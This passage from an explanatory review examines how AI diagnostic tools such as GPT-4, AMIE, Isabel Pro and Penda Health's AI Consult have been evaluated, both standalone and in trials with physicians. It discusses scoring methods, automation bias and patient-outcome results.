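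A geometric mean, the fifth root of the five accuracies multiplied together, would penalize imbalance without depending on the order of the domains. It gives 0.62 for the balanced model and 0.49 for the uneven one. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) uses a plain average of diagnosis, differential diagnosis and treatment, which also ignores order but lets strength in one make up for weakness in another. (The paper calls this average "balanced accuracy", although it is unrelated to the average of sensitivity and specificity.) Its score for differentials deducts a point for each suggestion beyond the tenth, or beyond twice the number of reference diagnoses if that is higher, so a tool can add wrong suggestions up to that limit without losing points.

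### What a single index discards

Any index that combines several qualities sets how much strength in one makes up for weakness in another. PrIME-LLM gives equal weight to its five domains, so better answers about treatment can offset a failure to think of the right disease. Net benefit treats a set number of unnecessary scans as canceling out one detected dissection. Readers can't recover the separate qualities from the total or weight them differently.

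The weights do not matter if one tool is at least as good as another on every measure, as both versions of MAI-DxO were against o3 on accuracy and cost. They matter when each side is better at something. Gemini included the right diagnosis in its first three suggestions more often than the specialists did, but the specialists' first suggestion was right more often, and they were better at judging when to trust it. Gemini might be better for someone who wants a reminder of possible diseases, and the specialists for a patient who needs a decision about treatment.

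## Whether an accurate tool makes physicians more accurate

Most published accuracy figures are for tools tested without a physician. In a clinic, a physician usually reads the tool's suggestions and then decides. MAI-DxO and o1 outscored physicians in standalone tests, but those results don't show how accurate a physician using either tool would be. That depends on which cases the tool gets right and on what physicians do when they disagree with it.

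### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose a physician correctly diagnoses 60 of 100 cases, and Tools A and B each correctly diagnose 70. Tool A is right about 58 of the 60 cases the physician got right and 12 of the 40 the physician got wrong. Tool B is right about 40 of those 60 and 30 of those 40.

When only the tool is right, the physician can adopt its correction, but a wrong answer from the tool may lead a physician to give up a right one. The table is based on the assumption that physicians adopt half of the corrections and give up one in ten of their right answers when the tool is wrong.

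| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right without the tool | 60 | 60 |
| Useful corrections on offer | 12 | 30 |
| Corrections adopted | +6 | +15 |
| Right answers at risk | 2 | 20 |
| Right answers given up | −0.2 | −2 |
| Assisted accuracy | 65.8% | 73% |

As in McNemar's test, let b be the number of cases that only the tool got right and c the number that only the physician got right. If physicians adopt a share u of the useful corrections and give up a share g of the right answers at risk, then:

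change in correct diagnoses = u × b − g × c

A standalone comparison gives only b − c, which is 10 for both tools. Tool B improves accuracy more than Tool A whenever u is larger than g, that is, whenever physicians can to some extent tell good corrections from bad ones. With u at 30% and g at 50%, assisted accuracy would be 62.6% with Tool A and 59% with Tool B, so Tool B would make the physician slightly less accurate than working alone. A physician who always followed the tool would score 70% with either.

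If the tool is far more accurate than the physician, g matters much less and u matters more. Suppose the physician is right in 40 cases and the tool in 80, with b = 44 and c = 4. With the shares used in the table, assisted accuracy is 61.6%, which is a large improvement but still 18 points below the tool's accuracy.

### Three trials with written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested GPT-4 in late 2023 with 50 US physicians, about half of them still in training. They randomly assigned 25 to use ChatGPT along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other 25 to use those resources alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases from the set that Berner and colleagues used in 1994.

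Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing who had used ChatGPT. The median score was 76% with ChatGPT and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That 92% does not measure diagnostic accuracy. Missing answers scored zero, which favored a program that can fill in every box in seconds over a physician with about nine minutes per case. The score also comes from three attempts at six cases, and the interval for GPT-4's lead over the control group runs from 2 to 30 points. On the final diagnosis alone, the odds of an at least partly correct answer were 1.9 times as high for physicians with ChatGPT (0.9 to 4.0), so a useful benefit is still possible. The result is now mostly of historical interest because much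 stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but it was an early demonstration that access to an accurate model is not enough.

The AMIE trial, published in *Nature* in 2025, was more encouraging. For each of the 302 CPC cases, one internist made a list unaided and then revised it with search engines and other references. Another did the same with AMIE and could also use the references. Top-10 accuracy was 51.7% with AMIE and 44.4% with search engines. The preprint, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, gives 36.1% for physicians without AMIE's help.

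The 36.1% seems to be the unaided accuracy of the physicians who later used search engines. Unaided accuracy across both groups was 33.6%, so the physicians who later used AMIE would have started at about 31%. The published counts fit this reading. With AMIE, physicians added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and, by this calculation, dropped it in 11. With search engines, they added it in 37 and dropped it in 12. Accuracy therefore rose by about 21 points with AMIE and 8 with search engines, a larger difference than the 7 points between the final scores.

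AMIE helped physicians include the right diagnosis in their lists but hardly helped them rank it first. They ranked it first in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search engines. Their lists also grew, from a median of six diagnoses to eight with AMIE and seven with search engines.

ALLIANCE, a 2026 trial by Knitza and colleagues, tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool with European approval for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease. The diagnosis physicians ranked most likely was correct in 33.3% of answers with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% with usual resources. Physicians with the tool averaged 94 seconds per case, and the others averaged 206.

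With about 120 answers per group, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is at least 12 percentage points, and three cases are too few to represent rheumatology. The time saving is much clearer and would be worthwhile if accuracy really is the same, but the trial is too small to establish that.

| Tool and measure | Physicians unaided | With usual resources | With the tool | Tool alone |
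|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning score | – | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| AMIE, top-10 | 33.6% | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| AMIE, top-1 | 15.9% | 24.3% | 25.2% | 29.2% |
| Prof. Valmed, top-1 | 22% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Prof. Valmed, top-3 | – | 39.2% | 49.2% | 47.6% |

The 22% is the accuracy of the physicians in the Prof. Valmed group before they consulted it.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the control group could use. The ALLIANCE physicians improved by 11 points when they consulted Prof. Valmed, and a trial with an unaided control group might have reported that as the tool's benefit. But the ALLIANCE control group did just as well, and its members were encouraged to use anything except language models, according to the trial's registry entry as reproduced by Syfrah. For a hospital, the relevant comparison is with usual resources, because its physicians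 already have them.

The tools also differed in how much more accurate they were than physicians. Prof. Valmed alone was no more accurate on its first suggestion than physicians with references, so physicians could gain from it only by recognizing when it was right. Its first three suggestions were more accurate than theirs, and physicians who used it scored 10 points higher on that measure, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29).

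GPT-4 could in theory have helped physicians the most, but they used little of what it could offer. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survive consulted it, so they either never saw its best answers or saw them and did not use them. Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the physicians' instructions was part of the problem. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while the physicians wrote theirs on the spot, and nine of the 25 had used the program at most once before. In the AMIE trial, the case was already loaded and the screen showed a suggested opening question. Physicians using AMIE still scored 7 points lower than AMIE alone, so they must have left out some correct diagnoses that it could have given them.

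The physicians in ALLIANCE had the opposite problem. MedPage Today reports that the researchers found substantial over-reliance on the tool, Prof. Valmed, and little under-reliance. The physicians were as accurate with the tool as it was alone, which would happen if they had simply copied its first answer, though equal totals don't prove that they did. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57% while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so they became more overconfident as well as more accurate.

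*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that directly tested whether physicians rely on wrong suggestions. The 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians' top diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for physicians who received error-free recommendations.

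If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases fell by about 29 points. Only about 70% of the physicians looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Every physician in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the 29 points combine the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the right advice that the other group received. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

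Physicians and a tool can do better together than either alone. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, at 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the other students. Perhaps they spent the extra time checking the model's answers, while the physicians in ALLIANCE accepted their tool's answers without checking. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differed in their participants and tools.

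### Isabel Pro in Swiss emergency departments

In trials with written cases, someone has already questioned and examined the patient. DDx-BRO, the trial that Marcin and colleagues had planned, tested a tool with physicians who had to do this themselves. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 1,204 adults at four Swiss emergency departments. The trial enrolled patients with abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or vague complaints such as weakness, because these symptoms are more likely to be misdiagnosed.

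The departments alternated between periods with and without Isabel Pro, which had the highest pooled retrieval rate (89%) of all the tools in the review by Riches and colleagues. When the tool was available, a resident physician entered the findings right after examining the patient and received a list of possible diagnoses. Study nurses reminded physicians who forgot.

Since nobody can establish every emergency patient's true diagnosis, the researchers used a composite measure called diagnostic quality risk. A patient counted as positive if any of these happened:

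- the patient died within 14 days
- the patient needed unscheduled medical care within 14 days
- the patient moved from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of arriving
- the diagnosis at 14 days differed from the emergency department's

Two physicians who did not know whether Isabel had been in use compared the diagnoses.

The result was positive for 100 of 559 patients with Isabel (18%) and 119 of 645 without it (18%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.30). If the rate without the tool is 18%, that interval is compatible with a rate of about 14% to 23% with it.

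To check the composite, two emergency consultants reviewed the full records of 50 positive and 50 negative patients. They found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 54% of the positive group and 4% of the negative group. The composite is therefore associated with diagnostic error, but almost half of the positive patients had no such error. At these rates, about 10% of trial patients were positive and had a missed opportunity. If a tool prevented a third of those errors and their consequences, the composite would fall from 18% to about 15%, which is less than the fall of five percentage points the trial was designed to detect.

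The composite also combined outcomes that differed in opposite directions. Fewer patients had their diagnosis changed with Isabel than without it (7% versus 9%), but more needed unscheduled care (12% versus 11%). Either difference could be due to chance. But changed diagnoses are the part closest to diagnostic accuracy, and an improvement there would be hard to see in a total made up mostly of unscheduled care.

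One secondary result suggests that Isabel barely affected the diagnoses physicians recorded. Although it was meant to help them consider more possibilities, 79% of patients seen with Isabel and 78% of those seen without it left the emergency department with no alternative diagnosis on record. Physicians may have considered Isabel's suggestions and ruled them out before the patient left. Each resident also discussed every patient with a consultant, who may have caught some of the errors that Isabel could have prevented.

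Hautz and colleagues point out that physicians can make only reasoning errors on a written case. In an emergency department, they also fail to collect information, get interrupted and look after several patients at once. A list of diseases doesn't correct these problems, and physicians can't enter a finding into Isabel if they haven't noticed it.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about four years and see patients without a doctor.

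*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Penda had randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic to have the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with it (95% confidence interval 7 to 24%). The published figures imply that errors occurred in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it.

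OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis, and selected the 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the visits. The physicians did not know which visits had involved AI Consult. They rated the written records of a random sample of visits and never saw the patients, so an "error" means a diagnosis that looked wrong from the record. Pairs of raters agreed only modestly on whether a record contained a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23).

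Random disagreement between raters would not favor either group, but a difference in the notes could. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. A fuller note can make the same diagnosis look better supported. The fall in errors therefore probably reflects both better diagnosis and better documentation, in unknown proportions.

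AI Consult did not clearly change how patients said they felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those seen with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Whether patients seek care elsewhere can also be a misleading measure. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek it (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they got what they wanted.

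The study also shows how often clinicians ignore good advice. The software generated warnings that clinicians without access could not see, so Korom and colleagues could count how many visits ended with a red warning unresolved in both groups. At first the figure was 35 to 40% in both, partly because the software was slow. After Penda fixed this, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, the figure fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. Clinicians with AI Consult made 6% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it in the first month, which could be chance, and 16% fewer afterwards. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its standalone ability cannot explain much of the change.

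In one case from the first month, AI Consult repeatedly advised giving an infant oxygen and reassessing the infant's breathing. The infant later died, and Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician had seen the warnings.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomized trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and coming to harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the possible failures without knowing which group a patient belonged to.

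| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with it were 0.77 times the odds without it (0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment matters because one clinic saw 23% of the AI Consult patients and only 9% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that double-checks notes.

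The same six physicians also reviewed 2,000 records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, put this kind of finding in the headline of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Yet clinicians with the tool did not clearly find more of the specific diseases the trial counted. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% without the tool, and malnutrition in 38% of the young children assessed, compared with 36%. Both differences could be due to chance.

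Clinicians again left much of the advice unused. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red-warning outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. The trial offered no incentives to follow the advice. Individual patients may still have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. One such case among several thousand patients would barely change the failure rate.

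### Cheap tests and trials in care

Supporters of standalone testing can argue that trials with physicians are slow and expensive. DDx-BRO took a year and screened 15,845 patients to test one tool. The results of the randomized trial at Penda appeared almost a year after it ended, when stronger models than GPT-4o were available. With written cases, researchers can test every new model on the same set and plant errors in its advice without endangering anyone. A poor result is also informative, because a tool can correct a physician's mistake only if it gets that case right itself. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* calls benchmarks a natural starting point but acknowledges that they do not measure usefulness in care.

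Others argue that only trials in patient care can show a benefit. Hautz and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support routine use of these tools to improve diagnosis in acute care, although Isabel had done well at listing the right disease. Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, told TIME that the first Penda study set a powerful precedent because it involved thousands of patients in a real-world setting.

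Studies of written cases can't show whether a tool benefits patients, because they don't measure patient outcomes. But a trial in patient care can easily miss a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions. If a trial a tenth of that size finds no significant difference, that is weak evidence that the tool is useless. A hospital that required proof of fewer deaths would reject almost every tool, including good ones.

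Standalone tests would screen tools better if they measured how much physicians could gain from them. Publishing b and c would distinguish Tool A from Tool B without further testing. Researchers can then run the tool on real patients without showing clinicians its output, as Penda did for half of its clinicians, and count how often it would have corrected the clinician and how often it would have misled them. If the tool would have made few useful corrections, it does not need a trial with 100,000 patients.
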